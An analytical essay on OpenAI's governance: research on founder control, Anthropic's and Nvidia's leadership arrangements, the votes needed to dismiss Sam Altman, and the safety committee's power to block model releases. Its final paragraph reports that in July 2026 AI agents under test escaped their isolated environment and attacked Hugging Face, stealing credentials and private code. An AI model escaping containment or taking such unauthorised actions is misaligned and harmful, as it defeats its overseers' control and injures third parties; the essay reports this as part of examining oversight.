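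Altman fits the description of a superstar fairly well. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* concludes that OpenAI would be "a very different company" without him, which is what people tend to think of a superstar, though a different company need not be a worse one. OpenAI's history departs from the theory in one respect, because the directors of 2023 did not defer to Altman. The belief that he was irreplaceable had a visible effect only afterwards, when the staff revolted. At a nonprofit, then, this belief may have less effect on whether the board acts than on whether its decision survives.

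A leader can also make himself harder to replace. Economists cited by Hamdani and Kastiel have argued that managers may steer a company toward investments that are worth more under them than under anyone else. Contracts for computing power could have that effect, whether or not Altman intended it, if suppliers signed them largely because they trusted him. Deals that only he could make may be used to defend his free hand, but they are also a way OpenAI might come to depend on him.

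### What the research on founders has measured

There is good evidence that companies run by their founders can do well. In *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance*, Fahlenbrach (2009) studied 2,327 large US listed companies between 1992 and 2002, of which 361 had a founder as chief executive for at least part of that time. An investor who put equal amounts into the founder-led companies from 1993 to 2002 would have earned 8.3% a year more than a standard benchmark predicts. The advantage was still 4.4% a year after Fahlenbrach allowed for industry, company age, the chief executive's shareholding and other differences. Founder-led companies also spent up to 22% more on research and development and up to 38% more on capital investment, the sort of long-term bets that Goshen and Hamdani expect a confident founder to make.

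A founder whose company is doing well is more likely to stay in charge, so success might explain the founder's presence instead of the other way round. In his work on valuation and investment, Fahlenbrach addressed this problem with two facts that should affect whether a founder is still around but not how well the company is doing now. One was whether the company bore a founder's name when it first sold shares to the public. The other was whether it dated from before 1940, in which case its founders had probably died. He did not apply this method to the stock returns, so the 8.3% and 4.4% figures are less reliable as estimates of what founders achieve. An earlier study of 47 founder-led companies in the 1980s and early 1990s found no overall effect on returns.

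Other researchers have found that founders do harm. *Til Death Do Us Part* (2022) describes considerable disagreement in the literature and lists several studies with negative results. Timing may explain some of the disagreement, since research that Hamdani and Kastiel review suggests that the founder's advantage is common in a company's early years and disappears as it matures. They also cite studies of how share prices react when a chief executive unexpectedly dies or falls ill. Shareholders tend to lose more when the executive is fairly young and new to the post, or works in an industry that depends on skilled people. They gain on average when an older, long-serving and entrenched executive suddenly leaves. Altman is in his early forties and OpenAI depends heavily on skilled people, but he has been in charge since 2019, so these findings do not show which group he belongs to.

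Fahlenbrach studied whether a founder was chief executive, not whether anyone could remove him. Wasserman (2017), in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, measured control more directly, using data on 6,130 American start-ups between 2005 and 2012. He counted two levels of founder control, keeping the chief executive's post and keeping control of the board. Each level was associated with a valuation 17.1% to 22.0% lower, and the gap was especially large in companies at least three years old.

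Wasserman's explanation is that a growing company needs outside money and talent, and the best investors and recruits want a say in return. Lew Cirne, the founder of Wily Technology, gave investors three of the five board seats. They replaced him with a professional manager, who sold the company for $375 million in 2006. Cirne admitted that he could not have created that much value himself. Wasserman followed start-ups that answered his survey more than once, to separate the effect of control from lasting differences between companies. This does not rule out every other explanation, because a company whose prospects suddenly improve may attract investors strong enough to demand board seats.

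The two sets of results are compatible, because a founder may be good for a company while the power to keep him in place no matter what is bad for it. The founders in Fahlenbrach's sample had lasted long enough to run some of the largest companies in the country, and most founders who failed had already left.

Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel made the legal argument against permanent founder control in a 2017 article, "The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock". Dual-class companies give founders shares with extra votes, which can keep a founder in control for life even as the company's needs change. Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that the drawbacks of this arrangement grow with time. They favor sunset clauses, which end the extra votes after a set period or event. Under such a clause, a founder might have a free hand while outsiders cannot judge the plan, but would have to earn it again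 later.

The finance professor Jay Ritter found that technology companies that listed with more than one class of stock since 1980 beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Three years is too short to test an argument about drawbacks that build up over decades. Investors are also more willing to give extra votes to founders they already admire, so the companies able to adopt this structure may have been the most promising ones to begin with.

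Formal control can also be weaker than it looks. *Ousted* (Aran and Pollman, 2023) collects cases of founders who resigned under pressure despite having a majority of votes or other strong protections. Falling performance, legal trouble, angry employees and bad publicity can all make staying more painful than leaving. Aran and Pollman could not say how often this happens, and they note that some founders keep their positions or later return.

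None of this research measures safety or benefit to the public. Fahlenbrach's main results concern share returns, company valuations and investment, and Wasserman's concern the prices investors put on start-ups. Harm to outsiders affects these figures only if it eventually costs the company money. A lab that released a dangerous model early and captured the market would count as a success as long as nobody made it pay for the damage. Hamdani and Kastiel warn that shareholders who profit from a superstar's leadership will tend to tolerate misconduct that hurts other people if it does not greatly reduce the value of their shares.

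Investors can also spread their risk across companies. Aran and Pollman suggest that people who buy shares in founder-controlled companies may be acting sensibly, because one Google can make up for several failures. The public has no similar way to offset a serious accident at one lab with another lab's success. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) warns that a founder may pursue a "costly, fanciful vision" that increases his own influence and exposes the company to too much risk. At a frontier lab, people who never invested also bear some of that risk.

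### Founder control at Anthropic and Nvidia

Anthropic has given its founders much stronger voting rights than Altman has. Its October 2026 filing to go public describes a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on almost all shareholder decisions, held by a company that the seven co-founders own. Public investors share the other 49.9%. The Class F share carries no right to profits, and new stock cannot dilute its votes. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the Class F share lets them keep these votes after they do.

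But a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board through a single share of its own. In October four of the trust's five seats were filled, by the head of a health charity, the head of a security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The trust's right to elect a majority does not expire. The founders' share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds it. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote, the share follows the public's votes.

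Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is one of those seven founders, and he cannot cast their 50.1% alone. Even if all seven agreed, they could not elect a majority of the board. The Class F share makes a hostile takeover, the central danger in the theory of amoral drift, practically impossible, because no bidder can buy more than 49.9% of the votes. Anthropic's founders have therefore protected themselves from investors, but the board can still dismiss the chief executive. Whether the trustees' directors would ever dismiss Amodei is as uncertain as whether OpenAI's would dismiss Altman, but the design shows that a frontier lab can seek public investment without promising that its leader will stay.

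Nvidia is an example of what can happen when such a leader leaves. Huang had run the company for 33 years but was only its fourth-largest investor, with a stake of about 3.61%, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026). On 8 November 2026 the board announced an investigation into his relationship with a technology executive whom US officials reportedly believed to be a Chinese spy, as Martin reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (2026). Four days later Huang resigned as chief executive, president and director with immediate effect, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair* (2026). The finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive, and the board appointed the first chairman in its history.

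Nvidia's shares fell by between 12% and 14% when the market opened. By about midday they had recovered most of the loss and were down roughly 4%, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026). Nvidia was worth more than $4 trillion before the news, so the remaining loss was still at least $160 billion, but that is a modest fall for losing a chief executive many people thought irreplaceable. The investigation had been public for four days, so investors may already have expected Huang to go, and some may have been relieved that the scandal was over. One morning's trading is weak evidence of how Nvidia will do without him over several years.

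Huang then offered to return. Nearly 200,000 people, including Musk, signed a petition asking Nvidia to take him back, but the board refused on 17 November, five days after his resignation, Constantin reported. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, had agreed to reinstate Altman within five days of dismissing him in 2023.

Nvidia's board had an easier time than OpenAI's. Huang resigned, so nobody knows whether the board would have voted him out. The public had some idea why he left. Kress, finance chief since 2013, took over at once, whereas Mira Murati, whom OpenAI's board chose to replace Altman, worked to bring him back. Nvidia's board faced a petition, which is easy to sign, while the people pressing OpenAI's board supplied the company's labor and computing power. Still, the directors of a company at the center of the AI boom let its founder go and kept to their decision under pressure. Greg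 Brockman said that OpenAI would continue to work with Nvidia. Huang may have made the early bet on OpenAI himself, but the business between the two companies did not depend on his keeping his job.

### Whether speed requires a leader nobody can remove

The need to act quickly is a persuasive reason to let a lab's chief executive sign a large contract without a month of meetings, but it is not a reason to make him impossible to dismiss. A board can have the power to remove him without approving each of his decisions beforehand, and the contracts he has signed remain in force after he leaves.

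OpenAI's record supports the distinction between a chief executive's freedom to run the company and protection from removal. The old board could remove Altman without warning, but that did not slow his release of ChatGPT, which Helen Toner says came out before the directors had heard of it. Huang built Nvidia into one of the world's most valuable companies while owning less than 4% of its shares, and Jobs owned less than 1% of Apple.

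Defenders of a free hand can reply that the threat of dismissal does harm before anyone is dismissed, and that this harm is hard to see. A chief executive who fears the board may choose safe projects that look good within a year, or spend his time keeping directors happy. Goshen and Hamdani's theory gives good reason to take this seriously. But the remedy could be much milder than permanent control. Directors could agree to give a chief executive notice of their concerns, or promise him a fixed term except in cases of serious misconduct. A sunset clause would also be milder, since it would end his control after a set period.

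Another reply is that a founder whose job is secure might hold back a dangerous model that investors want to sell, while a leader whom shareholders could fire might not dare. This is probably the best argument for founder control at a lab with a public mission, and it helps explain Anthropic's Class F share. It is a weak argument for OpenAI, because the directors there answer to the Foundation rather than to investors. Freeing Altman from the Foundation would end oversight by the people whose job is to care about safety, without reducing the commercial pressure.

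Goshen and Hamdani's premise that outsiders cannot verify a founder's vision also weakens the case for giving him a free hand, because outsiders may be no better able to verify what he says about risk. OpenAI's directors made this complaint in 2023 when they said they could not trust the information Altman gave them. A founder who asks for patience over a product may deserve it, since the worst likely result is that investors lose money. When he asks for patience over a model's safety, people who cannot check his claims have much more at stake.

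Altman himself has warned that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI while everyone else lost their say. "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future," he told the podcaster David Senra in an August 2026 interview (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). Wheatley took the remarks as a veiled criticism of Amodei. OpenAI's lawyers had given a similar warning in the letter to Bonta, writing that AGI could end up "in the hands of a few powerful individuals and entities" without a public mission.

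Altman was talking to Senra about society as a whole and did not propose a rule for his own job. One could believe both that no company should dominate AI and that each company needs a strong leader. But Altman went further in court in May 2026, when he said the founders had not thought that AGI could be under any one person's control. If OpenAI builds AGI, a chief executive whom nobody could overrule or remove would come very close to that control.

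## Whether the board could dismiss him today

OpenAI's directors can still legally dismiss Altman, but they would have to act through a company board that did not exist in 2023, and they would probably need more votes than the old board did. If the company board refused, the Foundation's board could intervene.

### The route through two boards

In 2023 the nonprofit's board controlled the whole business, so four of its directors could dismiss Altman. He now runs OpenAI Group, whose own directors appoint its chief executive and can dismiss him. Under paragraph 2 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, the Foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and the "power and authority" to remove them. If the company's directors refused to dismiss Altman, the Foundation's board could replace them with people who would. OpenAI also writes on its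 website that the Foundation "can replace directors at any time".

The memorandum gives the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation sole power to appoint directors but not sole power to remove them, although Obsolete reported on the day of the deal that it would have both. Delaware's conditions, listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), make the same distinction. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, its founding charter, also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

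Investors would find this power hard to use. When the recapitalization closed, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, so the other shareholders would have needed about 90% of their own shares to reach two-thirds of the total. They could not have done that without Microsoft's 27%. The Foundation's stake may since have fallen to about 22%, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), if OpenAI issued new shares for all of the $122 billion it raised in March 2026. Even then, the others would need about 86% of their shares. With enough votes, they could remove three of the company's nine directors in a year, whether for opposing Altman or for protecting him, but the Foundation would choose the replacements.

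The Foundation's power to appoint comes from its Class N stock. Catherine Bracy, who campaigned for California to intervene in the restructuring, explains in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and still control the company's board. New investors therefore cannot take control by buying shares. But the Foundation's directors can give up the Class N stock, because paragraph 2 leaves that decision to them. OpenAI expects to list its shares in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the Foundation will keep its powers afterwards.

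OpenAI was considering special rights of this kind by February 2025, when its board rejected a $97.4 billion offer for the nonprofit's assets from investors led by Musk. Fortune (2025) reported that keeping some of the board's powers might help OpenAI resist hostile bids and overrule other investors. Companies often use such rights to protect founders, but OpenAI's belong to a board, so they protect Altman only while most of its members want him to stay.

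The Foundation can also stop the company from weakening some parts of this arrangement. Under paragraph 7 of the memorandum, OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to amend its corporate governance guidelines or to issue more Class N stock. It also needs approval for any change to its charter or bylaws that would "disproportionately and adversely" affect the Class N holder's rights. A bylaw that made it harder for the company's directors to dismiss the chief executive might not need approval under that test, because it would restrict the directors rather than the Foundation.

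Dismissing Altman as chief executive would not remove him from either board. Only the Foundation or the shareholders can remove a director of OpenAI Group, so his colleagues on that board could not. The Foundation's board would also have to remove him as one of its own members. Until it did, he would still have a vote on who should direct the company.

### What the directors would have to consider

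The directors' duties depend on which board they are acting for. Paragraph 5 of the memorandum requires the Foundation's directors to act in support of the mission, with loyalty and care, and they owe their duties to the Foundation, the mission and the public. OpenAI Group's directors must weigh the mission alongside shareholders' interests. Not For Private Gain warned in a May 2025 letter that the new company's directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless OpenAI wrote one into the charter. The attorneys general obtained such a duty only for safety and security decisions.

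The memorandum does not settle whether dismissing the chief executive falls under that rule. It very likely would if the directors found that he had hidden a model's dangers from them. If he had misled them about a business deal, they would probably have to consider what his departure might cost investors. The nine people who sit on both boards could therefore face the same question twice and owe a different duty each time. The memorandum requires them to take yearly training on keeping those duties apart. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give the training.

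Both boards must also inform themselves before they act. Delaware holds nonprofit directors to largely the same standards as directors of ordinary companies, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). The duty of care requires them to be reasonably informed, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the organization's interests above their own. The firm thought OpenAI's structure and public statements about its mission may have complicated the question of loyalty in 2023. Helen Toner argued that year that the company's destruction might serve the mission. A director of OpenAI Group who argued this today would have to show that the dispute was about safety or security, or else explain how she had weighed the shareholders' losses.

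### How many votes a dismissal would take

The nonprofit's bylaws from January 2016 let a majority of directors add or remove board members, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. In November 2023, when the board had six directors, a majority was four votes.

OpenAI Group seems to have a stricter rule. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports that bylaws adopted in October 2025 require two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors to agree to dismiss the chief executive. This is thin evidence for such an important rule, because Shopifreaks is a newsletter about online retail and its short item relies on an analysis by David Schizer, the law professor whom Musk's side paid to testify at the trial. The item does correctly describe the board as eight people, seven of whom could vote. In May 2026 the company's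 board had seven directors, and Zico Kolter attended as an observer.

Two allies on the board may not have been enough to protect Altman, although Schizer reportedly concluded that they would be. Six of the seven voting directors were not employees, and two-thirds of six is four, so the four directors who did not back him could still have dismissed him. Two allies would have saved him only if the rule requires more than two-thirds, or if it also counts Altman, in which case his opponents would have needed five of the seven votes.

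This discrepancy matters less now that the board is larger. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined in July 2026, which gave OpenAI Group nine directors, eight of them from outside the company. Under the reported two-thirds rule, dismissing Altman would take six votes, whether the rule counts only the eight outsiders or all nine directors. He would keep his job if three outsiders supported him. A simple majority would take five votes.

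Even with that rule, Altman would need more allies today than he did in 2023. He and Greg Brockman then held two of the six seats, so the other four directors all had to agree to dismiss him. Today the dismissal would go through even if two outside directors refused. But six people would have to agree without any of them alerting Altman too early. Ilya Sutskever was already worried about this when he needed to confide in only three colleagues.

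One reasonable defense of a two-thirds rule is that it makes it harder for a narrow group to dismiss a chief executive in haste. Employees might also take a decision by six of eight outside directors more seriously than one by three outsiders and Sutskever. Critics usually say such rules entrench managers. Shopifreaks, citing the shareholder advisory firm ISS, adds that only just over a third of S&P 500 companies had supermajority rules in 2024. Those rules generally concern shareholder votes on matters such as mergers and charter changes, so the figure is a poor guide to how boards vote on their chief executives.

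The two-thirds rule may also take fewer votes to repeal than to satisfy. Many Delaware companies let their directors amend the bylaws by a simple majority. If OpenAI Group does too, and this rule has no special protection, five directors could repeal it and then dismiss Altman. Shopifreaks does not report how the company can change the rule.

The Foundation's board has 11 members. If it still decides by simple majority, as the 2016 bylaws provided, six of them could replace the company's directors. Suppose that four of OpenAI Group's eight outside directors wanted to dismiss Altman and four did not. His opponents would be two votes short of the six they needed on the company's board. But if Kolter and Paul Christiano, who sit only on the Foundation's board, joined them, they would have a majority there. They could then replace two of Altman's supporters on the company's board and have enough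 votes to dismiss him.

They would first have to find two new directors. The memorandum bars Kolter from the company's board while he chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and paragraph 14 requires at least one more Foundation director to stay off it. The newcomers would have to be willing to dismiss one of the world's best-known chief executives almost as soon as they arrived, and they would need enough information to satisfy their duty of care. Altman would probably know what was happening by then, since he sits on the board that would vote to appoint them.

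This example shows why it matters that some directors serve only on the Foundation's board. The other nine directors serve on both boards, so without Kolter and Christiano the Foundation could overrule the company only if some of its directors voted differently in their two roles. The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to have at least one "current" Foundation director besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI's website described this as a director who would "transition" to that board alone. OpenAI instead appointed Christiano, a newcomer, about six weeks before the deadline. Delaware's version requires only that two directors not be on the company's board, and the *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of the company, accepts that OpenAI met the requirement. If a sitting outside director had left the company's board instead, seven outside directors would have remained on it,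 and five of them could have dismissed Altman.

### Who has joined and left since 2023

Altman and Adam D'Angelo are the only directors from before the dismissal who are still on the board. D'Angelo, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers made up the whole board until March 2024, when OpenAI announced three additions: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a physician and nonprofit leader; Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former senior Sony executive; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Altman rejoined the board at the same time, so he had no vote in choosing these three, but he was already back as chief executive and may well have given his opinion.

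Altman already had a seat on the board when all the later members joined. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, and Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, joined later in 2024. Adebayo Ogunlesi, a senior managing director at the investment company BlackRock, joined in January 2025, and Taylor announced the appointment, Parameter reported. Simo left the board to become an OpenAI executive, and Summers left in November 2025.

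OpenAI Foundation announced Vélez and Vince as new directors on 21 July 2026, the same day OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Vélez founded Nubank, a digital bank with more than 135 million customers. Vince runs the financial services company BNY and was once chief risk officer at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, which is useful experience for overseeing a company. But Taylor's welcome focused on how the two would help as OpenAI "serves more businesses and people around the world".

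These are the Foundation's 11 directors as of September 2026. The last column uses the business ties that Not For Private Gain listed that month, shortly before Christiano joined.

| Director | Joined | Boards | Business ties to OpenAI or its market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Original director; returned March 2024 | Both | Investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers |
| Adam D'Angelo | Before the 2023 dismissal | Both | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer |
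| Bret Taylor (chair) | November 2023 | Both | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | March 2024 | Both | None listed |
| Nicole Seligman | March 2024 | Both | None listed |
| Paul Nakasone | 2024 | Both | None listed |
| Zico Kolter | 2024 | Foundation only | None listed |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | January 2025 | Both | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data center fund |
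| David Vélez | July 2026 | Both | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | July 2026 | Both | Runs BNY, an OpenAI customer |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | Foundation only | Joined after the list appeared |

The existing directors choose the new ones, but the Foundation did not say in its two 2026 announcements who proposed them or how anyone voted. Four of OpenAI Group's eight outside directors, D'Angelo, Taylor, Desmond-Hellmann and Seligman, got their seats before Altman's 2023 dismissal or while he was off the board. The other four joined after his return. If he strongly influenced those four appointments, he could already have the three allies he needs. There is no public evidence that he did, and a director can turn against the person who recruited her.

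### The WilmerHale review

On 8 December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the removal of Altman and Brockman from the board and Altman's dismissal as chief executive. According to OpenAI, the firm went through more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board, the board's advisers and OpenAI's executives.

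OpenAI released a summary of WilmerHale's findings on 8 March 2024, when it also announced Altman's return to the board. The firm concluded that the old board had "broad discretion" to dismiss him but that "his conduct did not mandate removal", as Fortune (2024) reported. It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust. It also found that the directors had not realized how much the dismissal would destabilize OpenAI, and that they had not given Altman a chance to respond to their concerns. After the review, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman.

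The summary left out the evidence, so readers could not learn which of Altman's statements the firm had examined, what witnesses had said about them, or whom the firm had believed. Much of what the public now knows about the complaints, including the contents of Sutskever's memo, came out later through Musk's lawsuit.

Critics also objected that the published findings avoided the old board's main charge. WilmerHale found that the directors had not acted because they worried about money, about how safe or secure OpenAI's products were, about how fast it was developing them, or about what it had told its customers, partners and investors. But the directors had accused Altman of a lack of candor with the board, which is not on that list. The summary refers to a "loss of trust" without making clear whether he had misled them or they had misunderstood him.

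The finding that his conduct "did not mandate removal" also leaves open whether dismissing him would be wise. Very little that a chief executive does legally obliges a board to dismiss him, so directors usually have to use their own judgment, and WilmerHale concluded that they had broad discretion. The finding may mean that the firm found no proven lies to the board, since those would arguably have made removal necessary, but one sentence in a summary is weak evidence for that.

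Another reason for caution is that the committee belonged to the board whose creation Altman had made a condition of his return. Its members had an interest in a finding that would end the dispute. But the result did not wholly favor Altman. It confirmed that the old directors had acted within their rights, and D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him, was on the board when it accepted the review.

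A future board could quote WilmerHale on the board's broad discretion to dismiss Altman. It could also avoid the mistakes the firm identified by preparing for the reaction and hearing his side before it voted. But a hearing would give him time to rally his supporters. The directors in 2023 gave him no warning for fear of this, and he still rallied enough support to return within days. A board that had already gathered its evidence and chosen a successor would have less reason to fear a hearing.

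### How independent the directors are

Paragraph 15 of the memorandum requires most of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides for itself whose outside interests "could compromise their judgment". Altman is the only employee on the board, so the company can count up to eight of its nine directors as independent.

Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on this point because six of the nine directors, including Altman, have business ties to OpenAI or its market. The number has grown since the recapitalization closed, when Obsolete counted four of eight directors who plausibly did not qualify: Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo and Ogunlesi. Summers, who was not on that list, has since left, and the two new directors both run companies that buy from OpenAI.

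Some of these ties are more serious than others. Nubank and BNY are large institutions that could buy AI models from somebody else, and neither depends on Altman personally. Taylor's position is more delicate because Sierra builds its products on OpenAI's models and he supervises Altman. D'Angelo's ties are close too, but he was already running Quora when he voted to dismiss Altman.

Directors who might want an executive job at OpenAI also have a reason to stay on good terms with Altman, who could offer them one. Simo joined the board in 2024, served on it while OpenAI pursued the restructuring, and then became the company's chief executive of applications. Her move does not show that she had been lenient with Altman as a director.

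OpenAI says its two boards overlap to advance the mission and commercial success together and "to avoid fragmented governance". This is reasonable for routine business, where separate boards might give the company conflicting instructions. But it is a poor argument in a dispute over the chief executive, because the Foundation's power to replace the company's directors is useful mainly when the two boards disagree. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers. This would matter a great deal in a dismissal, because lawyers who also advised the company would have two clients with opposing interests.

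Paragraph 16 offers some protection. It requires OpenAI Group to have three committees made up only of independent directors, covering audit and risk, pay, and nominations and governance. Altman cannot sit on any of them, so their meetings could give the other directors a regular chance to compare what he has told each of them. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation of the committees' existence or membership.

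Altman's investments have given the board a chance to show its independence. He holds more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. They include a stake of about $1.7 billion in the fusion energy company Helion, which has been in talks to sell power to OpenAI. The board issued a new conflict-of-interest policy in March 2024, Gizmodo reported. Taylor testified in 2026 that Altman had been forthcoming about possible conflicts and had volunteered a note on them before any formal change to the policy, according to EM360Tech. That is to Altman's credit, but directors with no stake in the other company also need to judge whether the deal is good for OpenAI. OpenAI has not published the details of its policy, so outsiders cannot tell whether Altman has to leave the room when the board discusses a company he partly owns.

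Only three of OpenAI Group's outside directors, Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman, have no business ties listed by Not For Private Gain. If a dismissal takes six votes, at least three directors with listed ties would have to support it. On the Foundation's board, Kolter and Christiano would bring the total to five, one short of a majority. The deciding vote might then come from Taylor, who has defended Altman in public since 2024, or from D'Angelo, who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 but saw that decision reversed within five days.

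## Whether the safety committee can overrule him

Dismissing Altman would take the votes of at least a majority of directors, and perhaps two-thirds. Blocking the release of a single model should be easier, because the Safety and Security Committee can veto it without dismissing him.

### Who decides on a release

OpenAI's rules give Altman the first decision. The company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three of them: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model with High capability makes an existing danger considerably worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must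 have safeguards even while developing it.

Employees test the model and report to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI's own leaders. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. He or his delegate also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. He can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The group is therefore not a check on him, though its advice may still carry some weight, because employees can ask for a summary of it and might learn that he had ignored a warning.

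Under the framework, the committee reviews such decisions and can demand reports from management, but the power to reverse them belongs to "the Board". Two months before publishing these rules, OpenAI (2025) had described the committee as stronger, writing in an update for the Paris AI summit that it had "the authority to delay a release".

Journalists have also differed on who has the final say. In November 2026 Stokel-Walker wrote that Altman or his delegate ultimately decides whether a model is safe enough. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, wrote that the committee has the final say. Each account describes part of the process, in which Altman decides whether OpenAI should release a model and the committee can then block the release.

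OpenAI does not seem to have changed this rule since August 2026, although it promised that month to update the framework. In September Not For Private Gain found that the latest version still dated from April 2025, despite a commitment to review it at least once a year, and that it did not mention that OpenAI now had two boards. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was "working on a framework" to set down its newer practices for training. Stokel-Walker was still describing the old decision rule on 19 November.

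OpenAI published another document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) described the new document as applying parts of the Preparedness Framework, which it called "the foundation" of its approach. The new document mainly covers models that OpenAI has already released to the public, so it adds little oversight of models still in the laboratory, where the most serious incident of 2026 began.

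### What the memorandum gives the committee

OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the board. Altman led it with three other directors, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, according to Carrier Management (2024). He left the committee that September, when Zico Kolter became chair. The nonprofit's board set out the committee's present authority in a written consent dated 15 September 2024. OpenAI has not published the consent, but the California Attorney General's memorandum quotes a line that gives the committee oversight of safety and security in "model development and deployment".

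Paragraph 9 of the memorandum keeps the committee inside the Foundation and requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Paragraph 10 entitles the committee's chair to attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and to receive any information about AI safety that the company's directors receive. Paragraph 11 lets the committee order safeguards or halt a release even when the model is below OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority.

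Under paragraph 11, the committee can block the model's release because its members distrust the test results, without proving that Altman broke the Preparedness Framework. An approval right is also more useful than a right to object, because the company has to wait for an answer. With only a right to object, the members would have to notice a problem before the release date.

The scope of the approval right is much less clear. It must be "consistent with current practice", meaning the practice before the recapitalization, but OpenAI has not said publicly what that practice was. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI also hasn't explained which decisions it counts as safety and security decisions. The release of a new flagship model surely counts, but a contract with the Pentagon might not. A design change that makes a model cheaper to run but harder to monitor might not count either.

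Paragraph 8 requires the members of the committee and the company's board to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". A director can cite this rule to defend delaying a product at great cost to investors, and would break it by approving a dangerous model to protect revenue.

But a director could sincerely think that releasing a model quickly would serve the mission because a less careful competitor would otherwise take the lead. OpenAI's framework already allows a similar argument. If a competitor releases a model of comparable danger without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announces the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's.

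Paragraph 8 also applies to directors, while the framework has the chief executive decide on releases. Altman is both, but the paragraph does not clearly bind him when he acts as chief executive. The committee's members might therefore be the first people in the process with a clear legal duty to disregard financial interests.

The memorandum does not let the committee punish Altman if he defies it. The Foundation would have to enforce its contract with the company, replace the company's directors, or ask an attorney general to step in. If he ignored a veto, the result would be the fight between the boards that the veto was meant to avoid. But he would have much more to lose than in an ordinary disagreement, because he would be openly breaking a commitment to the state of California.

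### The two delays

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026. He said the committee had formally requested two delays and met no pushback. He said it had also asked many other times for information or more data before its "final review", which delayed the model too. OpenAI was a defendant and stood to gain from evidence that its nonprofit still had some power, but Kolter was testifying under oath about events he knew firsthand.

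His mention of a final review suggests that the committee examines models before OpenAI releases them, which it would have to do to approve them. The informal delays are also encouraging, because they suggest that the members read what management sends them and sometimes find it incomplete. The directors of 2023, by contrast, had complained that they could not rely on what management told them.

Kolter spoke of requesting delays, not ordering them. Altman may have accepted the requests because he agreed with them, or because he knew the committee could insist. The committee would be a working check only in the second case. It may also have made formal requests only when it expected him to agree.

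OpenAI has not disclosed which two models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. Altman's acceptance would be impressive if the committee held back a flagship model for three months while a competitor launched its own, because that would have hurt OpenAI's business badly. It would tell us very little if the delay was a week on a minor update. Kolter's quoted testimony does not give the dates, so the delays may have come before the recapitalization, when the committee did not yet have its rights under the memorandum.

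### What the committee knew about Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of models with reduced safeguards, AI agents running on those models escaped their isolated test environment, according to the company's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face and stole internal credentials and copied private code.

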